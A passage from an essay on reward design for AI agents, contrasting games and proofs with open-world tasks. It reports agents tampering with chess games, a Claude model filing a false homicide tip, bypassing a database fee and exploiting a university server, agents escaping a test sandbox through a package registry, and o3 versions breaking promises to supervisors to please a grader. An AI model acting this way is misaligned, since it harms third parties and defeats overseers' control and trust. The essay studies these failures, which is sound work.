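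These results make it risky to infer from a higher test score that a model learned from its checker, especially for Qwen2.5-Math, but a checker's verdicts can still matter. Bottman and Oblomkov ran a similar control on a task about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Some models received the reward for an honest answer only if the checker accepted the accompanying proof. Others received it by lottery, with the same average reward at the start. At one setting, just below the point where honesty should earn more reward than bluffing, all four runs with the checker ended with 68% to 85% honest answers, and every lottery run collapsed into bluffing. The checker's verdicts made the difference because the reward rose as the model's proofs improved. Experiments by Helff and colleagues and by Arunkumar and colleagues also show that changing only the checker can change what a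 model learns.

### Absolute Zero

RLVR usually uses questions that people supply. DeepSeek collected tens of thousands of questions, each with an answer or a set of tests. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one language model both writes and solves the tasks, much as AlphaZero played against itself.

The tasks are about short computer programs. The model proposes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. That gives a complete record, and hiding one part of it creates a task:

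- In deduction, the model gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it gets several inputs and outputs and writes the program.

Given a program that returns the smallest number in a list and the input [4, 2, 7], the deduction task is to find the output, which is 2. The abduction task is to find an input that gives 2, and any list whose smallest number is 2 is correct. The computer can check a proposed list by running the program on it, so nobody has to write an answer key.

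The algorithm starts with a pretrained language model, whose first attempts rely on knowledge of programming learned from human text. The "zero data" in the title means only that the system needs no human-written practice questions.

It also restricts what the model can practice. Before accepting a proposed task, the system checks that the program runs, is safe, and always gives the same output for the same input. A program that sends an email or looks up today's prices would fail at least one of these checks.

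## Requirements that open-world tasks leave unstated

Open-world tasks, such as sending an email or looking up today's prices, take place among people, software or physical things, and nobody has listed all the facts and limits that matter. Even a clear success criterion that a program can check reliably usually doesn't limit how the task may be done, whereas the rules of a game limit how players may win.

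### Rules that create what they govern

The philosopher John Rawls's 1955 paper "Two Concepts of Rules" contrasts two views of what a rule is. On one view, a rule summarizes past decisions, so people may set it aside when a new case seems different. On the other, rules define a practice, and some actions exist only within it. Rawls's example is baseball. People can throw a ball or run across a field at any time, but they can steal a base or strike out only during a game. A batter with three strikes can't argue that a fourth would be better for everyone, because a fourth strike doesn't exist in baseball.

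John Searle drew a similar distinction in *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules govern behavior that exists without them, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create new forms of behavior and typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a game of chess, for example, an attack on the king that no legal move can stop counts as checkmate. If a player picks up the opponent's pieces and arranges them around the king, the board may look exactly as it does after a checkmate, but it does not count as one.

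In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Each game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning its rules, such as getting a golf ball into a hole. Winning requires reaching that goal by permitted means, and the rules deliberately forbid more efficient ones. Someone who puts the ball in the hole by hand has reached the goal but hasn't won, because they were no longer playing golf.

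AlphaZero's success criterion was winning by legal moves, since its simulator offered no others. DeepMind could therefore leave strategy unspecified without risking a win that no chess player would recognize as one.

Even in chess, the win condition doesn't contain every limit that players care about. Tournament players are not allowed to consult a computer during a game, but a player who secretly does so can still deliver checkmate, and loses the point only if an arbiter finds out. AlphaZero needed no such rule because it could only choose moves.

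### Cutting a cloud bill by 30%

Many companies rent computers and storage from a cloud provider. Suppose one of them pays $100,000 a month and tells an AI agent to cut the bill by 30%. A program can check the result by comparing two invoices. The agent finds five possible changes:

| Change | Monthly saving | Cost that the invoice doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down idle servers | $12,000 | None |
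| Commit to a year's use in return for a discount | $10,000 | Less freedom to change providers |
| Delete the backups | $20,000 | No way to recover lost data |
| Turn off the security logs | $9,000 | No way to trace a break-in |
| Run fewer servers at busy times | $11,000 | Customers have to wait |

The company would probably welcome the first two changes, but together they save only $22,000. Every plan that reaches $30,000 includes at least one change that the company would regret. The plans with the fewest changes involve deleting the backups and making one other change.

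If the company forbids deleting backups, the agent can still reach the target by adding either of the last two changes to the harmless ones. If the company forbids those two as well, the agent can save at most 22%. It should then report that it can't reach the target, but a pass-or-fail reward gives that report the same score as doing nothing.

"Cut the cloud bill by 30%" describes a state of the world that an agent can bring about by any means, including deleting the backups. No rule voids the result if the means were bad, whereas Suits's golfer who carries the ball to the hole doesn't win.

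### Chess on a real computer

Chess can also become an open-world task. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told language models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

The rules of chess were the same as for AlphaZero, but they no longer limited what the player could do. A model with access to the computer can also tamper with the game's files and running programs. It can produce a board on which the enemy king is trapped, which in Suits's terms achieves the goal without winning the game. A checker that reads only the final position would accept this board, while one that replays every move could reject it, provided the model can't alter the record of moves.

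The models' behavior is partly defensible, because someone who is told to beat an opponent that is far too strong, and who is also given access to the computer, might take the task for a security puzzle. But that reading is possible only because the instruction didn't settle what kind of task it was. Two people who sit down at a chessboard rarely need to discuss this, but anyone who gives a task to an agent with wide access has to say what kind of task it is or trust the agent to guess correctly.

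### Why nobody can finish the list

Adding the missing limits to the criterion raises a problem similar to one that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described in 1980. He wanted programs to reason about whether an action, such as crossing a river in a rowboat, would work. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. People can always think of another condition, so the list never ends. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

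His own solution was to let a program assume that nothing unusual stands in the way unless it has information to the contrary. This is a sensible default for predicting what will happen, but it is less safe for an agent searching for savings, because a thorough search is likely to turn up the unusual cases nobody thought to mention.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same difficulty for a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. A reward for one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no value, so the robot will accept great damage for a tiny gain. The paper suggests that the designer really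 wanted the robot to perform the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Researchers can write out those constraints for a toy world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small puzzle in which an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal and may have to push a box aside. The researchers also keep a separate performance score, which subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, since the agent can't undo either. They can specify these penalties because the world contains only one box and a few walls.

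Instead of listing each kind of damage, a designer could penalize change in general. Amodei and colleagues consider several versions of this idea and find a problem with each:

- A penalty for any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist changes made by other people. If somebody put a cup on a table, the robot would have a reason to remove it.
- A comparison with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop it.
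- A penalty for having influence depends on how the designer measures influence. One standard measure counts the number of distinct choices available, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single yes-or-no choice. Such a penalty could even reward the robot for breaking a vase now, since it would then no longer have the option of breaking it later.

### What a contract leaves to everyone else

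People have long faced this problem when they hire each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

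Several of the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give also apply to the cloud bill. The company may not have thought of the security logs, or it may have decided that a complete list of requirements would take too long to write. It may care how long customers wait but have no way to verify this from an invoice. Or it may plan to correct the instruction once it sees what the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even when designers are careful.

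Research on jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure, shows that the employer may do better with a weaker incentive or a fixed salary than with strong rewards for the measured parts. A school that pays teachers according to test scores encourages them to spend time on test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Test scores and completed repairs are easy to count, but rewarding them can still do harm. This is a problem for anyone who wants to state only a success criterion, because a checker can be perfectly accurate about one part of a task and still make the overall result worse.

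Incomplete contracts between people usually work. A worker paid by the box will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by the implied terms that law and custom add to every agreement. The contract can leave these terms out because both sides know them. A worker who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it.

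No fixed rule about vases could replace this knowledge. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, but those same patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what a community's norms require in a particular situation, as people do. They consider programming the norms into a machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

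### Language models and ordinary limits

Unlike the robots in these examples, which had no information about vases, a language model is pre-trained on text about vases, backups and police work. It can usually explain why a company would want to keep its backups. Perhaps people no longer need to state ordinary limits, because the model can infer them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

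One case shows how an incomplete list fails. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and used the page's tip form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

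Few people would need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case, and a language model has surely read enough to know why it is wrong. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, it may have known that inventing evidence is wrong without recognizing that this applied to what it was doing, because it treated a real form as part of an exercise.

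Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude gets around an obstacle when it should have stopped. In one, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. In another, a model that couldn't reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis exploited a flaw in a university's server. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, none of which led to anything.

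The fee was an explicit limit that the agency had set, and the model found a way to avoid it. Knowing ordinary limits doesn't help much if the model puts finishing the task above them. Once the agent with the cloud bill runs out of harmless savings, it also has to choose between reporting failure and finding another way. An outcome reward for completed tasks would favor finding another way, since an attempt that stops at a restriction never passes. Training is therefore a plausible cause of persistence, but these cases don't establish it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

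It is hard to tell how common these failures are because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. The cases could be a tiny fraction of what Claude did. Anthropic says they had minimal impact, and the police website had marked the false tip as spam.

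A rate does exist for a much harsher test, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The task was to break into something, so the rate for office work should be far lower. But any human tester would know to respect the boundary between a simulated network and other people's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to poor security practices, and also to motivated reasoning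 and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

The reply is therefore partly right. A language model can infer many limits that a designer of the vase robot would have had to list, so short instructions are far more usable than they were in 2016. But a company that relies on this needs the model to respect the limits nearly every time. If an agent respects them in 99.9% of tasks and the company gives it 10,000 tasks a day, it will break them in about ten tasks a day.

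### One example or every case

Showing that an agent will stay within its limits is a different kind of problem from showing that it can finish a task. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the difference by comparing two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI released mathematics papers that came from an unreleased model. Kang and Kim argue that in both systems, a model proposed candidates and a program checked each one. The July candidates were attacks, which the agents tested by running them, and the October candidates were proofs, many of which Lean could check.

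What differed was the kind of statement that people wanted to be true. Let R(a, w) stand for a check that a computer can always complete, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. The two kinds of statement are:

- **Existence:** there is some w for which R(a, w) holds. "This theorem has a proof" is such a claim, and logicians call the form Σ₁. One proof that passes the check settles it.
- **Universal:** R(a, w) holds for every w. "No input will make this program do something forbidden" is such a claim, and logicians call the form Π₁. One bad input refutes it, but no number of harmless inputs can establish it.

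The theorem itself may be about every number, as Goldbach's conjecture is. The claim that it *has a proof* still needs only one proof.

"Cut the cloud bill by 30%" is an existence claim in this sense. It requires the agent to find some plan that lowers the bill enough, which one invoice can confirm. "Don't damage anything" covers every action the agent might take in every situation it might meet. An outcome reward can therefore fully confirm that the first requirement was met, but for the second it can only add examples in which nothing went wrong.

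A more capable model doesn't remove this difference. A program could take a statement, try a limited number of candidate proofs from the best possible model, and answer "yes" if one passes and "no" otherwise. Every "yes" would be correct. If the program wrongly answered "no" for only finitely many provable statements, adding a table of those statements would correct every error and give a procedure that always determines whether a statement is provable. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists, a result closely related to Alan Turing's work on whether programs ever stop. So the program must wrongly answer "no" for infinitely many provable statements. With modest assumptions, the same argument applies to a program that looks for security holes.

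Missing a mathematical proof that exists does little harm, because the search only used some computing power and people still don't know whether the theorem is provable. Missing a security weakness is more harmful, because people act on the finding that there is none. OpenAI had tested its July environment, but the agents combined several weaknesses that the tests had missed.

Kang and Kim hold that a system without a proof of safety has no assurance of it, however well it did in testing. Most engineering is less strict. If an agent completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 0.3%. That is useful evidence for many purposes, but a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 violations in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's later work. KataGo's losses to the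 adversary, for example, could not be foreseen from its record in self-play.

In another respect, Kang and Kim are too optimistic about open-world tasks. They assume that a program can examine a single run and decide whether anything forbidden happened. Nobody had such a program for the police tip. The website's filter classified it as ordinary spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than ten weeks later. If people can't reliably recognize harm in a single run, ruling it out in all runs is even harder.

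### Tasks with a complete list of cases

The universal claim may be easy to check for the many useful tasks that aren't open-ended. For example, a computer could go through every possible input to the permission program that Arunkumar and colleagues used. An agent that renames copies of files in a folder has little opportunity to do harm, and somebody can compare the folder before and after.

Kang and Kim accept this. When the number of cases is finite and someone knows that the list is complete, checking them all amounts to a proof. Strictly speaking, the theorem about undecidable questions doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. But that number grows so fast that finiteness rarely helps. A machine with 300 bits can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary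 laptop has billions of bits.

The number of cases to consider depends less on an AI agent's task than on what the agent can access. Suppose the company with the cloud bill lets its agent do nothing except shut down servers from a list of 40 that an engineer has approved. The engineer can consider all 40 in an afternoon. The instruction to save as much as possible then becomes fairly safe, because the engineer has supplied the missing limits by restricting the agent's access.

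Restricting access also introduces a new universal claim, that the agent has no other way out. OpenAI's agents left their environment through the package registry, a service for downloading software and the only component with limited internet access. A barrier can be easier to check than the agent behind it, because someone may be able to list every path out of a small system, though the list may miss one.

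### A proof about a model of the world

A universal claim doesn't always require checking cases one at a time. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which relies on an invariant, a property that no step can destroy. Suppose the cloud agent can delete backups only through a command that refuses to remove the last copy of a database. The invariant is that every database has at least one backup. The proof has three parts:

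1. The invariant is true at the start.
2. No command available to the agent can make it false. The delete command leaves at least one copy, and the other commands don't affect backups.
3. As long as it is true, the agent hasn't done the forbidden thing, which is to leave a database without a backup.

If the invariant holds before a command, it also holds afterward, so it holds after any number of commands in any order. A proof of a few lines can therefore cover infinitely many possible runs. Kang and Kim note that engineers already verify some real software this way, and they recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that such a proof is possible.

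The proof covers only commands and copies, but the company cares about getting its data back. The last copy might be corrupted or three years old. The agent might also be able to close the storage's billing account, which would delete every copy without using the delete command. The proof would still be correct in these cases, but its model of the system would be incomplete.

Kang and Kim list four requirements for a proof of safety to protect a real system. The proof checker must be sound, the axioms must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must express what people mean by it, and the mathematical model must match the system people actually run. Proofs in pure mathematics also depend on the first three, and Lean's kernel bugs and the unfaithful formal statements show how they can fail. The fourth has no counterpart in pure mathematics, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't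 depend on how anyone has set up a server.

The July escape happened because of such a mismatch. OpenAI's tests treated the package registry as a way to download software, but the actual registry could also be made to send requests to other computers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof for the tested model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Pan and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when Lean accepted correct proofs about puzzle games whose rules their system had got wrong.

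A proof of this kind is still worth having because it replaces an endless series of tests with a few assumptions that people can examine, several of which are the same for every system. But it covers only the harms that somebody has written into the definition of safety, so an agent that provably never deletes the last backup can still turn off the security logs.

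## What people supply when no rulebook or checker exists

Developers train AI agents for open-world tasks even though nobody can write out every limit on how to do them. These tasks also lack much of what made games and formal proofs easy to practice. Results may come late or be disputed, and a failed attempt can cost money or do lasting harm. People have to collect the tasks, and any simulator only approximates the real setting. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction*, survey what developers build to make up for these gaps. They define an agent's environment as everything outside the agent, including the actions it can take, the feedback it gets and the behavior of other people. The rules of chess supplied nearly all of this for AlphaZero, but people have to build it for an office agent.

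### Organizing a conference, from request to grade

Huang and colleagues use conference scheduling as their example. Suppose a company wants an agent that can handle the request "Organize a two-day conference in May for 150 people, for less than $40,000." Nobody will know until May how well the agent did, and even then the organizer and the audience may disagree. An attempt can commit the company to a deposit, and the agent can't take back an invitation to the wrong speaker. The company holds one conference a year, while GRPO needs several attempts at the same request from the same starting point. An agent that can't yet use the booking system would also fail every time and learn nothing.

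To turn the request into a training task, a developer might take these steps:

1. Build a mock office with a calendar, a mailbox and a booking site that lists a dozen invented venues. A program resets everything after each attempt.
2. Have a language model play the speakers and answer the agent's emails.
3. Write several hundred variations of the request, some of them easy enough for a beginner.
4. Write tests of the final state. The agent must have booked a venue with at least 150 seats, spent less than $40,000 and put no speaker in two rooms at once.
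5. Write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, for qualities that the tests can't measure. A language model scores each attempt against it.

Suppose two attempts pass all the tests, and the rubric has three items:

| Rubric item | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related talks are in the same session | 4 | Yes | No |
| Invitations tell speakers what they need to know | 3 | Yes | Yes |
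| The agent tells the organizer that one speaker hasn't confirmed | 3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Attempt A gets the higher score, although the organizer doesn't find out that a speaker may not come. If the developer had given the first item a weight of 3 and the last a weight of 4, attempt B would have won by 0.7 to 0.6. GRPO magnifies the difference because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of these two attempts, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had passed and the other failed. A small change in the weights therefore determines whether training encourages the agent to report problems.

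### A likeness of an office

The developer also decides which features of a real office to include in the mock one. If the mock booking site charges no cancellation fees, the agent can reserve all twelve venues, compare them and cancel eleven. This passes every test, but doing the same at a real company could cost several deposits and annoy the venues.

Huang and colleagues describe several ways to simulate the tools an agent uses. Some early datasets contain only fixed sequences of tool calls, which prescribe one correct path for each task and don't let the agent react to what a tool returns. A language model can instead invent the tools' results, which is cheap, but the results may not match what real tools would return. Real online services are more accurate but can be expensive. A compromise is to let the agent use working tools on an offline database, such as a stored copy of Wikipedia.

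Most simulated environments pause while the agent is thinking, but the ARE platform lets events happen at any time. In a simulated office, for example, another customer could book a venue while the agent compares prices.

Physical tasks have the same problem. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) considers a robot that loads dishwashers. Engineers can't model every brand, arrangement of dishes and residue of soap, so they pick a sample and hope it is representative. They often randomize friction, lighting and the weight of objects so that the robot learns to cope with differences, but they have to choose what to vary and by how much.

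The tasks chosen can also be unrepresentative. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes GDPval, a collection of work tasks from OpenAI, as the best example of a test of practical usefulness, but notes that it leans toward unusually specific digital work. Tests are easier to write for specific tasks than for vague ones, so an agent may get the least practice at the vague requests that people often make.

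### Slow results and partial credit

Some tasks outside games and mathematics have a reliable score that takes a long time to obtain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained an agent to write programs that make predictions from data. A grader scores the predictions on data the agent hasn't seen.

They found that ordinary training favors quick solutions, because the training system runs many attempts at once and updates the model as results arrive. If it splits 600 minutes equally between a one-minute method and a ten-minute one, it gets 300 results from the first and 30 from the second, so the quick method has ten times as much influence. On one task, the agent settled on a method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65.

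Yang, He-Yueya and Liang correct this bias by multiplying each update by the time the attempt took. The correction works only if slow attempts finish during training, so it can't help with a conference held months later.

They also had to deal with programs that almost worked. A program that crashed while saving its predictions got the same score as one that never loaded the data, so they gave credit for seven steps, such as loading the data and training a model. A separate copy of the language model, kept fixed during training, adds commands to the agent's code to print a message after each step. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each message adds 0.1, so one that completes six steps and then crashes gets −9.4. A working program gets its real score instead, usually between −1 and 1. Faking all seven messages would therefore earn far less than a valid solution.

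With both changes, an agent based on a 3-billion-parameter model did 22% better on average across twelve tasks than one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger 2024 model that received no training on those tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks for which the small model could already produce a correctly formatted submission, so it didn't start from complete failure.

The partial credit is a process reward that deliberately favors a particular method, because a program gets all of it only by building and training a model. In one task, the agent had to pick out the part of a tweet that conveys its sentiment, and it settled on a short program that compared pieces of text without training a model. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang call this an exploit of the scoring, but the score measured only the predictions, and the researchers also cared about how the agent made them.

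### Rubrics and learned judges

Mathematics problems can be hard to solve but easy to check. Huang and colleagues contrast them with creative writing, policy-making and health care, where people can easily think of tasks but need expert judgment, or a long wait, to tell whether an answer is good. An expert can list in advance what a good answer includes, in a rubric, and a language model can then check each answer against it.

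Rubrics can provide much more feedback than a pass-or-fail criterion. In the study of heart-related medical questions, hardly any answers earned the pass-or-fail reward, but most earned some credit under other rubric-based rewards. More frequent credit is useful only if it goes to the better answers.

A rubric that only adds points encourages padding. In the experiment with the permission program, training with a reward that deducted nothing for irrelevant features made the model's explanations worse. A list of what a good answer should mention also encourages padding unless it penalizes unnecessary material.

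A learned judge is a model that developers train to score attempts, for example by showing it answers that people have ranked. This is useful when people can recognize a good conference program but can't define one. Their standard is implicit in the rankings, though, so it is harder to inspect than a rubric. The judge may also learn to reward another trait that the top-ranked answers share, such as length.

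### Measurements instead of opinions

Silver and Sutton think that rewards based on human judgments of an agent's proposals limit what the agent can discover. If the judge underrates a good strategy, the agent won't learn it. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which come from measuring the consequences of the agent's actions. People can still provide the measurements. For example, in a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), users report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercising, or how much a headache hurts.

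People can judge work by predicting its results or by observing them. AlphaZero's rewards were based on observed results, because they came from finished games. It learned to give up pieces for a long-term advantage, which an expert scoring one move at a time might have discouraged.

For the conference, a company could count how many people stay for the last session or register again the next year. These measurements could reward a good idea that nobody expected. But they take months to collect, require real conferences, and also depend on the weather and competing events. An agent could also easily raise attendance at the last session without improving the conference, for example by scheduling a prize draw there.

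Silver and Sutton expect users to help choose and correct the measurements. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post about their essay, describes a system in which one level represents the user's goal and another selects and combines measurements to serve it. A little human guidance could then direct a lot of practice. According to the post, Silver and Sutton don't explain what happens when two measurements conflict, or how the reward can adapt without drifting away from what the user wants.

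A reader commenting on *Physics of RL*, a post about how training shapes a model's reasoning, suggested that a powerful agent could raise the fitness reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise, since heart rate, sleep and steps don't measure coercion. Grounded rewards can reveal strategies that a human judge would miss, but people still have to choose the measurements and supply the limits they leave out.

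### Has the hand-engineering only moved?

According to the bitter lesson, human knowledge built into an AI system eventually holds it back. An agent trained in a mock office may have no conference rules in its program, but people decided what it sees, what it can do and what earns a reward. Their expertise may have moved from the program to the environment.

Park and colleagues argue that most of the human work in training robots is of this kind. They call it environment shaping, and it includes every design choice that makes training practical but isn't needed to model the physics of the task. To teach a four-legged robot to walk, for example, engineers penalize falls, let the robot sense the speed of its joints and start it on flat ground before introducing stairs. None of these choices follows from the goal of walking. Engineers seldom adjust the learning algorithm, but they have to redo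 the shaping for each new robot and task. Park and colleagues want researchers to automate this work.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) automates two of these choices: what the learner observes and what reward it gets at each step. Its system, LIMEN, starts with a task description, a simulator and a success criterion. In one task, a robot arm succeeds if it stays within 2 cm of a moving target on average. A language model writes one program that turns the simulator's data into observations and another that calculates rewards. LIMEN then trains an agent from scratch with these programs and measures how often it succeeds. The language model is given the best programs so far and some recent failures, and it writes a new pair. LIMEN tries 30 pairs in all.

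For comparison, the researchers also ran versions that could design only the observations or only the reward. These are the success rates for two of their five tasks, averaged over ten new training runs:

| What the system designed | Placing one object next to another | Following a target with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and reward | 99% | 45% |
| Observations only | 99% | 0% |
| Reward only | 19% | 70% |
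| Neither | 9% | 0% |

These figures support both sides of the argument. Each task used the same learning algorithm in every row, and changing only the observations raised success on the first task from 9% to 99%. This is strong evidence that the environment determines what an agent can learn, but no person designed those observations.

Human knowledge may still have helped, because the language model learned from text people wrote. Its rewards resembled those engineers write, with bonuses for reaching milestones and penalties for jerky movements. But this knowledge wasn't enough on its own. When the model wrote 30 reward designs for the first task without seeing any results, agents trained with them succeeded only 2.1% of the time on average.

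When learning from outcomes alone fails, people don't always have to write a process reward themselves, since LIMEN found its own using a success criterion. But Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that LIMEN needs a reliable measure of success and a simulator that provides details such as the exact positions of objects. A company training an agent to organize conferences has neither.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automated other parts of training for agents that operate computers, play text-based games or write code. The agent, a learned judge and the tasks all change during training.

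In the computer and game tasks, the judge evaluates each of the agent's steps three times, voting 1 for progress and −1 for a mistake or no progress. The step's reward is the outcome of the whole attempt, also 1 or −1, plus the average vote. If an attempt fails and the votes on a step are 1, 1 and −1, the step gets −1 + 1/3 = −0.67. The judge's reward for each vote is the vote multiplied by the step's reward, so the two favorable votes get −0.67 and the unfavorable one gets +0.67. This trains the judge to vote in line with the outcome. The outcome also limits the judge's influence, because the votes can bring a step's reward to 0 but can't reverse its sign.

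A language model writes a harder version of a task if the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, and an easier version if the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The system keeps the new version only if the agent's success rate changes in the right direction without going too far.

| What changed during training | Success on computer tasks | Success in text-based games |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 39.0% |
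| Agent | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Agent and judge | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Agent, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 60.2% |

Adapting the judge and the tasks accounted for about a third of the improvement on computer tasks and more than 40% in the games. Wang, Xie and colleagues also report that the trained judge's votes were a better training signal than outcomes that rely on human labels. But the judge learned to vote by comparing its votes with outcomes, so this doesn't show that a system could do without outcomes.

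People still had to provide ways to check the computer tasks, too. The system could make a task easier or harder by adding or removing hints, but a new goal needed new files to check whether the agent had achieved it. The team prepared these files in advance for variations of 47 of the 230 training tasks.

Both systems automate choices that can be tested against a success criterion. An observation, a reward or a practice task is useful if agents trained with it succeed more often. The success criterion itself can't be tested this way, because agents may succeed more often under a worse criterion that is easier to meet.

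### What many graders can teach

An agent may train in many environments, each with its own tests, rubrics or judges. All these graders give scores, so the agent may learn to work out what earns a high score instead of what the user wants. AlphaZero could not learn to score well without winning, because the rules that scored its games also defined winning. At the mock conference, however, attempt A scored well and left the organizer uninformed.

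*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat on tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns reward.

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.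 The other set reversed these preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. This table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

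The late version usually sided with the grader against OpenAI's leadership, even when leadership favored honesty and the grader did not. Its honesty when the grader favored honesty is therefore weak evidence that it would be honest elsewhere.

The team also tested preferences about coding style, such as two equivalent ways to write a loop. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions followed the grader over users or developers more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, gives a hand-picked example in which a late version was asked for a random odd number, was also shown stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

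These results come from one training run and may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always make models reward-seeking.

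One reason it might do so is that training can strengthen a trait that the reward doesn't target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulated learner. The reward stayed the same in every run, but the trait spread when it tended to accompany good actions and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

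The variety of the training may matter too. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An agent that makes 10,000 attempts in one environment can learn a great deal about that environment. If it spreads them evenly across 1,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts in each. In both cases, all 10,000 attempts can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader rewards, provided the habit carries over from one environment to the next.

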